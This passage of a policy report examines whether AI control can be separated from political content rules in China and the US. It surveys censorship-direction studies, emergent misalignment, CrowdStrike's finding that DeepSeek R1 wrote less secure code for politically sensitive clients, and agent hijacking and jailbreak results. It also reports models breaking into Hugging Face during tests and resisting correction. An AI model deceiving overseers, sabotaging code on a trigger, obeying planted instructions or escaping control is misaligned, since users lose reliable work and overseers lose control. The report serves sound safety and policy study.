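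Frank compared 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with 32 matched Western ones, pairing Tiananmen, for example, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Of 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets alike to within ten percentage points. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese subjects more often, by a gap of 74 points, but Amazon's Nova also showed a gap of 38. An earlier version of the test had given one Chinese model, Kimi K2, a gap of 88 points, but it used only eight prompts, so one changed answer could move the result by 12.5 points. With 32 prompts, Kimi K2's gap fell to nine.

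Refusal rates are also becoming a worse measure of censorship. On 16 Chinese-language prompts, Frank found that Qwen3-8B, from 2025, refused a quarter of the time, while two Qwen models from 2026 never refused. An automated judge gave the newer models' answers the maximum score for following the Party's line. That score is probably too high, because in a related task the judge flagged 43 answers as evasive and a human rater agreed about only 14. The trend is still plausible. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four newer Chinese models and found that 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A laboratory that counted only refusals could conclude that it had removed the censorship when the model was still evading questions or following the Party's line.

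### Whether political and safety refusals share parts

Frank's two 2026 studies are the most direct evidence on whether a model uses the same internal parts to refuse political questions and harmful ones. When a model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. Frank averaged these numbers over politically sensitive prompts and subtracted the average for similar, innocuous ones. The difference is a *direction*, which is roughly how political sensitivity shifts the model's internal state. Frank then did the same for harmful requests and compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

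The cosine stayed close to zero at almost every layer in four of five models, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI. It reached 0.93 in the early layers of the fifth, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, but only when Frank defined political sensitivity with a narrow set of prompts. With a broader set, the cosine dropped to 0.16, which Frank could not distinguish from zero.

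A low cosine is weak evidence of independence, because two directions picked at random in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The finding therefore rules out only a simple kind of overlap. Frank also reports that suppressing the harm direction in Qwen3-8B removed political censorship, even though the cosine was about 0.05. The result is not clear-cut, because about a third of the answers Frank classified under that condition were still refusals. All the models were small, with fewer than ten billion weights.

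Suppressing the political direction in Qwen3-8B stopped the model from refusing, but 39% of its answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The censorship seems to have relied on some of the same mechanisms as the model's knowledge of history. Three other models did not confuse events this way, but their share of accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53%. With 32 answers in each condition, that increase could easily be chance.

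Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that make a model refuse after it recognizes a sensitive prompt. Three small models had a similar arrangement, in which one component in the middle layers acts as a trigger and later ones strengthen the signal. When Frank disabled the trigger in Qwen3-8B, five of the six later components tested contributed less to refusal. The work covers both political and harmful requests, but it does not show that a single model handles both with the same components. The similar arrangement may just mean that refusing is a similar task whatever the reason. Disabling the trigger also had little effect on a model's behavior. A Microsoft model with its trigger disabled still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests.

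Internal signs can also mislead when they accompany a behavior but are not enough to cause it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), a version of R1 broke off its written reasoning immediately in almost every refusal, but when the researchers forced it to stop reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries.

### Taking the censorship out

A more practical test of independence is to remove political refusals and see what else changes. García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing did this to three Alibaba models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. They counted refusals on 340 prompts about sensitive Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests that every model should decline.

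| Model | Political refusals before | After | Harm refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion weights | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Reasoning model, 4 billion weights | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Standard model, 4 billion weights | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

The large model lost most of its political refusals and kept all of its harm refusals, which makes it the best available example of real independence between the two. In the small models, the two were clearly entangled. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to represent different reasons for refusing separately, while a small one combines them. If so, they should become easier to separate as models grow.

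That conclusion rests on one large model, whose architecture also differs from the small ones'. The result also depends on technique. The researchers tried eight configurations on the large model, and seven of them reduced its refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. The successful one lowered its score on an engineering exam by nine points. The researchers measured refusals, not accuracy, so the new answers could still contain propaganda.

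A more basic limitation is that the removal experiments only compare one set of forbidden subjects with another. Declining to help a fraudster is good behaviour, but it is not control alignment, and García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether their altered models still accepted shutdown. Other experiments have found that models sometimes resist correction, but they did not examine whether political training makes this more or less likely.

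### Side effects of narrow training

Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model picks up broadly harmful behaviour from training on one narrow task, are more closely related to control. Jan Betley and others first described it in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

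Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give dangerous advice and to say, in reply to ordinary questions, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, about half were misaligned.

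Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns something about the intent behind the answers, as if it had inferred that it was the sort of assistant that deceives people. The affected models still refused openly harmful requests, so a laboratory that checked only refusals would have missed the problem.

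The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception increased most, by 23 percentage points. They point out that the original eight questions were picked for their interesting results, and that a longer, preregistered list gave a rate of 6% instead of 20%. Only two of twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both of their training runs. Both are Chinese and have more than 200 billion weights. By contrast, all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three sets of bad advice. One of them recommended "absolute censorship" after being trained to give risky financial tips.

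Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected training runs, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. If they are right, the misalignment results from careless training, and learning the narrow task does not necessarily cause it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal state in partly the same way on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. That would explain how training on a narrow task changes the model's behavior elsewhere.

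Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data much closer to political content than insecure code is. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned right or left but were factually defensible and dry in tone. The right-leaning version moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences, while the left-leaning version moved left. Answers to a question with no obvious politics, whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the model thought of a particular social group, 28% of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. The right-leaning model's mathematics score stayed within a point of the original's.

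The effects of training on political content can spread well beyond its subject. But Graham and colleagues did not train a model to censor anything, and the spread they measured was mostly from one kind of content to another. A model that starts opposing environmental regulation after being trained on text about tax cuts may still obey an instruction to stop.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, is the one prominent study that connects Chinese political training with behaviour outside politics. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's full R1 model by running the weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app.

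The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a financial institution in Tibet or a group run by Uyghurs. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. None of the descriptions was relevant to the code. A second AI model graded the results for security. It identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time on 85 answers that a human had also graded.

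When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that R1 also wrote significantly less secure code for several other politically sensitive descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. R1 refused to write any code in 45% of the Falun Gong cases, often after planning the program in detail in its written reasoning.

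If political training caused the flaws, this would be a serious problem for the separation claim, because content alignment would have made a model less reliable at an unrelated job without the user's knowledge. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. On this view, R1 learned to associate certain names with something bad and behaved badly when they appeared, although nobody had trained it to sabotage anyone. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn to misbehave only when a trigger word is present, so the mechanism is possible.

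CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. R1 might have learned the association from ordinary text, without any special training by DeepSeek, since much Chinese-language writing about Falun Gong is hostile. The size of the effect is also uncertain. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so the Tibet result amounts to about twenty more flawed programs than usual. With 121 descriptions, a few differences of that size would appear by chance, and CrowdStrike's report mentions no correction for this. The pattern across several related names is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

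CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. Whatever their origin, these biases can apparently pass through training data into a model with an American base, so if each state decides content for itself, the effects may still spread to other countries.

A direct test would compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained to censor. Researchers could measure how often each copy stops on command, hides mistakes from its overseers or writes unsafe code when a forbidden name comes up. If the censoring copy did worse, Washington would have a reason unrelated to free speech to care about Beijing's content rules. If the copies behaved alike, the second premise of the separation claim would have the experimental support it currently lacks.

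## What Chinese and American rules ask of AI models

Nobody has yet shown whether political training makes a model harder to control. A company that wants to release a model must still satisfy its government, and the rules show how that government categorizes AI risks at home, though they are weaker evidence of what it would accept from a rival. China's binding rules addressed speech first, and voluntary guidance on loss of control came later. American federal rules cover both topics in less detail, although in 2025 one federal office evaluated Chinese models on security and politics in a single report.

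### How a Chinese model reaches the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China was regulating algorithms before chatbots became popular. From March 2022, its rules required platforms to register the systems that choose what users see and to "actively transmit positive energy". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) considers that clause too vague to enforce. But officials learned from running the register what information to demand from companies, and they later adapted the register for generative AI.

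The regulator's first draft rules on generative AI, in April 2023, required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars proposed softer wording, and Baidu lobbied quietly. The Interim Measures of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions but kept the duty to uphold core socialist values. Singer and Sheehan connect the softer rules with a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT. In their account, Beijing relaxes regulation when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The content rules can therefore be relaxed, but so far this has happened in response to Chinese companies and scholars, not at a foreign government's request.

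TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, turned the Measures into instructions engineers can follow. It issued them in February 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard replaced them on 1 November 2025. According to China Media Project, the national standard requires each developer to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank must cover every kind of output and every language the service supports, and the developer must update it at least once a month. The questions test for the 31 listed risks, the first of which are political.

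A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, gives an idea of what counts as a violation. In these questions, advocating human rights can be classed as a threat to state power, and talk of Taiwan's democratization is classed as undermining national unity. Even academic research or public art can be classed under terrorism and extremism. Some of the other risks on the list would be familiar abroad. TC260-003 also mentioned the danger that AI might write malware and, at one point in 2024, chemical and biological weapons. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found that the drafters removed the reference to these weapons from a later version.

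A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet these standards before it can legally launch the model. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Specialised teams from the regulator audit how often a model gives an appropriate answer to politically sensitive questions. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have nevertheless relaxed a little, because a chatbot answer about Tiananmen that the Party considers wrong reaches one user at a time, while a social media post can reach millions.

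### Loss of control enters the guidance

In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a list of nearly thirty risks paired with countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix of principles that begins with loss of control. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control", similar to the shutdown button that Soares and colleagues wrote about. They also want developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important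 changes from the first version.

The framework is not binding. A binding standard would have to specify who may trip the circuit breaker and how a tester checks that it works. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the top priority, but they think China will turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published the first framework in September 2024 and had mapped out the standards needed to implement it by the following January. Some were in force within a year. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. This record is encouraging, though the standards that moved fastest dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which regulators already knew how to do.

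Chinese policy moved closer to AI control in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration and two economic ministries issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) notes that earlier regulation had concentrated on model filing, content moderation and data compliance, and that officials were now treating agents as a separate subject. As translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the guidelines make safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements" and call for tools to detect, interrupt, block and recover from "non-compliant agent behavior".

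An engineer working on control alignment would want the same tools. But "non-compliant" could describe an agent that ignores a stop command or one that posts a banned article, and a tool that blocks the first could block the second. The guidelines support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Standards for healthcare and transport would mostly concern accidents, but it would be hard to write a media standard that didn't involve content.

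Testing shows the same mixture. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank with ties to the industry ministry, has run safety tests on Chinese models since 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports the July 2025 results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which included detailed assessments of how safely models write code. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in its safest class. CAICT has also reported a non-political fault, in which a harmless prompt about "the distance between two paths in a tree" made DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly.

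In another test, CAICT and the company Ant Group read R1's written reasoning and found sensitive material in 6% of cases. They called this a "new type of content security risk". Western safety researchers read the same kind of text to catch models planning to deceive their overseers. A laboratory that has learned to search a model's reasoning for either sensitive material or planned deception can also search it for the other.

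Chinese rules require a developer to update its test questions about Taiwan every month, but they do not require it to check regularly for loss of control, such as whether its best model can escape supervision. ChinAI quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped shape the Interim Measures, as saying that the rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Zhang, they depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government".

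### American rules on what models say

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into models. This is content alignment, since somebody has to decide which answers are neutral. But the order covers only what the government buys, so a company that ignores it loses federal contracts and can still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails the political test cannot legally launch its model.

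Federal policy on dangerous models is less strict. A later order, from mid-2026, invites but does not require companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Both national governments therefore set stricter conditions on content than on control, though China's conditions reach much further.

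The AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, extended American interest in content to foreign models. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Here "alignment" means agreement with the Party, so a Chinese company scores worse in Washington the more fully it satisfies its own regulator. Officials had already begun such tests. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a government memo in which officials scored Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 on whether they answered and on how closely their answers matched Beijing's positions.

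### The DeepSeek evaluation and its successors

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which NIST summarises in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or copied out login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models.

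The report treats all of these as shortcomings, but Beijing would not agree about all of them. A hijacked agent takes orders from a stranger instead of its principal, which is a failure of control in either country. Answering malicious requests is mostly a problem of misuse, which neither government wants. But if DeepSeek stopped echoing the Party's narratives, it would risk failing political tests in China.

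The political ratio also sounds more dramatic than the rates behind it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading Party positions in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless concluded from the evaluation as a whole that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

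CAISI has since published four more evaluations of Chinese models, the last of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. They measured different things.

| Published | Model | Security or safeguards | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | No |
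| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyberattacks only | No |

In the December report, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with V3.1's because CAISI had expanded its set of questions in the meantime. On the new questions, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528.

Later evaluations dropped the political measure. CAISI (2026) reported only on capability and cost when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered security again and found a marked improvement over the DeepSeek results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although automated attackers that kept refining their attempts broke it sooner than they broke the American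 models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyberattacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

It isn't clear why CAISI left propaganda out of its reports. Officials told it in June to pause public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo, but the May report had already left propaganda out, and two more reports followed in July. The change may not last. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August, complaining about the omission and asking whether CAISI would test for propaganda again.

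The GLM-5.2 report shows that an office can measure security without measuring ideology. American and Chinese engineers could go through it together and argue about hijacking without discussing Taiwan. The DeepSeek report would be harder to start with. In an August article, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cited both security flaws and agreement with the Party as reasons to "go on offense against China's AI developers". The security flaws alone could have supported an offer to help fix them.

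### What 44 documents have in common

The individual rules don't show how much the two countries' wider thinking overlaps. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure this by reading 44 policy and company documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations to see what each side tells its own public. They took 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American, sorted them by the risk or governance method each concerned, and graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" means most or all of the material agrees, "moderate" means there is some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" means most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

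| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested parties |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New institutions and rules; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
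| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong grades went to topics on which almost any two governments would agree. Control alignment falls mainly under "dangerous capabilities", a category that also includes weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion. The category received a moderate grade overall, but Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on weapons and only some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human oversight, which came up far more in the American documents. Any support the study gives the separation claim would have to come from the weapons material, which is mostly about misuse.

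The grades also depend on judgment, and other readers might have graded some topics differently. Two researchers graded each topic independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a statistic for how often people sorting the same material agree. The types of sources also differ between the two countries. About 85% of the American quotations come from the federal executive, many from one order by President Biden, while nearly half of the Chinese ones come from companies. Some of the overlap is therefore between Biden's order and documents from Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

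The study's most useful finding concerns a CAICT test from 2024. Hazardous chemicals were among its more than 20 items, and CAICT filed them under "content security", in a group of legal violations that also included gambling and pornography. The label affects what a tester measures. A content test asks whether an answer contains forbidden material. Biden's order asked how much an AI system adds to what a would-be attacker could already do, which one can write as

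uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the internet alone)

where P is the probability of building the weapon. If a model repeats a paragraph from a school chemistry book, it may fail the content test even though its uplift is close to zero. Another model might refuse every question about poisons and still, as an agent, solve the engineering problems that stand in an attacker's way. It would pass the content test with a dangerous uplift.

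CAISI saw a similar gap in GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests that openly described a malicious cyberattack, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. A Chinese and an American laboratory could both report testing for chemical or cyber risks and mean quite different things. Still, Siddiqui and colleagues see the two countries' evaluations converging. CAICT later renamed its "content security" category "bottom lines/red lines", but the new name alone does not show that CAICT had begun to measure uplift.

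The study covers documents collected in April 2024, and its analysis ended that June. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, so much of its American material no longer reflects American policy. China's national standard, Framework 2.0 and guidelines on agents all came later. Repeating the study today would probably turn up more on loss of control in Chinese documents and less in American federal ones, so the overlap might not have grown.

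### One regulator for both kinds of risk

China's habit of handling both kinds of risk together makes cooperation harder. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the regulator uses it to include the political security of the Party. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed an "AI safety" pledge that included red-teaming. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saw in it "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project replies that ten of the signatories contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values first, and that "safety" probably means the same thing in the pledge as in the standard. The pledge's wording fits both readings, so a list of the tests each company has run would help more in deciding between them than further study of the text.

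Another problem is that the Americans would be working with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversaw Framework 2.0 and also audits answers about Tiananmen. If American experts helped its technicians design better tests, the technicians would use some of that skill for censorship, and members of Congress would be right to ask how much. Beijing also has reason to be suspicious. CAISI has a mandate to ensure American dominance of international standards, and Lutnick presented its DeepSeek report as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI".

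China, unlike the American federal government, has the power to keep a model off the market until it passes a test. If TC260 added a requirement that agents halt on command, every company that wanted to launch one would have to meet it, whereas CAISI could only ask companies to comply. A joint standard on stopping might therefore take effect sooner in China than in the United States. The Chinese regulator would be enforcing it with authority that comes from the political tests.

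The tests are less useful than the authority. A bank of 2,000 questions shows only what a model writes in reply, whereas finding out whether an agent accepts shutdown requires testers to give it a long task, interrupt it halfway and check the logs to see what it did next. That takes simulated environments and different skills. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating the most advanced risks lags behind America's. American experts would have more to teach here than to learn, which worries people who fear helping a rival.

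The filing system also comes too late to address some of the worst risks. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a company is still testing or uses only for its own work. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which no check on public launches would have prevented. To guard against a similar escape, Chinese regulators would need to inspect laboratories long before a company files anything.

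The two sides could therefore work around the mixed regime if they choose the institutions carefully. CAICT would be an easier partner for CAISI than the Cyberspace Administration, because it already tests code as well as content and has ties to the industry ministry. CAICT and CAISI could begin with hijacking, where both have reason to want better scores, without sharing their political questions. If the Cyberspace Administration later wrote the resulting test into its filing rules, American experts would have strengthened a system that also enforces censorship, but they would not have helped write its political questions.

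## What Chinese and Western scientists have signed together

In Shanghai in July 2025, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, two senior staff at CAICT, signed a text about AI escaping human control. They signed it with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and with Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Chinese and Western experts have signed or written at least ten such texts since 2023. These texts are the best evidence that people from the two countries can describe the dangers of AI without first agreeing on values, but they are much weaker evidence of what either government would accept.

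One of the earliest joint statements was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of Baidu. The sentence doesn't mention values, but it is so short that it also omits almost everything else, including who should do what.

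Most of the longer texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Zhang started this Track II series in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Some members also publish together. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems.

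### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024 the group agreed on five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
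3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

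The third line is mostly about misuse, and the others are about control. None of them refers to culture, morality or politics, so a censor and a civil libertarian could both accept the list, though they might disagree about the word "unduly". If a ministry puts an AI agent in charge of a region's power supply, the agent gains great influence, and whether people consider that too much will depend partly on their opinion of the ministry.

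The fifth line covers only deception of designers and regulators about the other red lines, so it avoids the dispute over chatbots that mislead the public because officials order it. The scientists may have drafted it narrowly so that everyone could sign, or they may just have been thinking about what goes wrong in laboratories.

Some of the red lines prohibit abilities, and others prohibit actions. The fourth forbids the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, so a company could cross it even if its model never attacked anyone. Models have since moved closer to that line. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed about half the steps of a simulated network attack in the joint British and American test of July 2026, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month. In Shanghai in 2025, the group instead called for red lines on actions that AI must never take. This is easier for companies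 to accept, because they can keep a dangerous ability as long as the model doesn't use it. But it gives outsiders less warning, because a test can reveal an ability before it is used.

To enforce the lines, IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that officials can see the most advanced systems and stop dangerous ones from spreading. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line. They and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, though neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome such audits.

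Registration would be easier for China, which already has a filing system. The scientists kept political values out of the red lines, but the Cyberspace Administration, which would probably enforce those lines in China, runs the filing system and uses it to check what models write about Taiwan.

### How the other texts treat values

The first dialogue did include values. In the Oxford statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories wanted advanced systems to be aligned with their designer's intent "as well as appropriate norms and values", and separately asked for sufficient human control. They therefore wanted both control alignment and content alignment, but didn't specify which norms were appropriate. They also listed convincing misinformation as a near-term danger, although the two governments often disagree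 about what is misinformation.

The Oxford signatories were more precise about control. They want operators to immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies, and governments to cooperate in preserving the ability to do so. That would be hard for a model whose weights anyone can download, as the copies could be on computers in dozens of countries. But the separation claim depends on demands like this one, because a team can check whether a copy is running without evaluating its answers about Taiwan.

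At Venice in September 2024, the group came closer to proposing a separation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", apart from their competition over AI capabilities. But the statement doesn't separate control from values, so a Chinese official could accept it while insisting that safety includes the political security of the Party.

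The Venice signatories proposed that the developer of a very capable model should have to present a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the design is safe, and that independent auditors should examine it. National versions of this system could vary, but the signatories wanted states to make them comparable and recognise each other's results. Mutual recognition seems workable for a test of self-replication. It would be awkward if a Chinese certificate also covered loyalty to the Party, because an American regulator could recognise only the self-replication part.

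No statement from the dialogues explicitly proposes that each country should choose its own AI values. Readers who find support in them for separating control from values are mostly relying on what the scientists left out. The omission is reasonable evidence that the scientists didn't need to address values, since people who disagree about free speech still wrote several pages on audits and shutdown. It doesn't show that they agreed to leave values to each state.

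*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) helps show where values would enter joint research. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Xue and Zhang were among the lead authors. The *Consensus* divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems and intervening after release.

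Researchers can assess the risk of losing control by testing whether a system can copy itself or evade monitoring. A Chinese and an American team could run such tests together without discussing what the system is for. Developing a system, however, requires someone to specify its purpose and decide whose wishes count when people want different things. The OECD article says that AI should be "aligned with human values", which is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify which values.

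The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a broader appeal from September 2025, brings in politics more directly. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and Zeng endorsed it. Its list of dangers includes systematic human rights violations. Chinese chatbot tests can count advocacy of human rights as a violation, so Beijing and Washington would have trouble agreeing on where to draw that line.

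The next month, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Yao and Zhang were among the signatories. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Scientists from both countries could work together on the first condition, but the second is political, and an elected government and a one-party state would measure public support very differently.

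### From loss of control to misuse

The most recent dialogue, in London in April 2026, was mainly about people attacking other people with AI. The statement appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title refers to preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society. The signatories expect people with very few resources to obtain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. They mention loss of control only at the end, among further risks.

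Preventing hackers and terrorists from misusing AI is a more promising subject for the two governments. Siddiqui and colleagues found more overlap between Chinese and American documents on weapons than on systems that evade human oversight. The signatories also say that China and the United States have a particular responsibility for coordination. However, the separation claim is about systems that escape the people in charge of them. Since even a perfectly obedient model can help a terrorist, an agreement on misuse would do little to support that claim.

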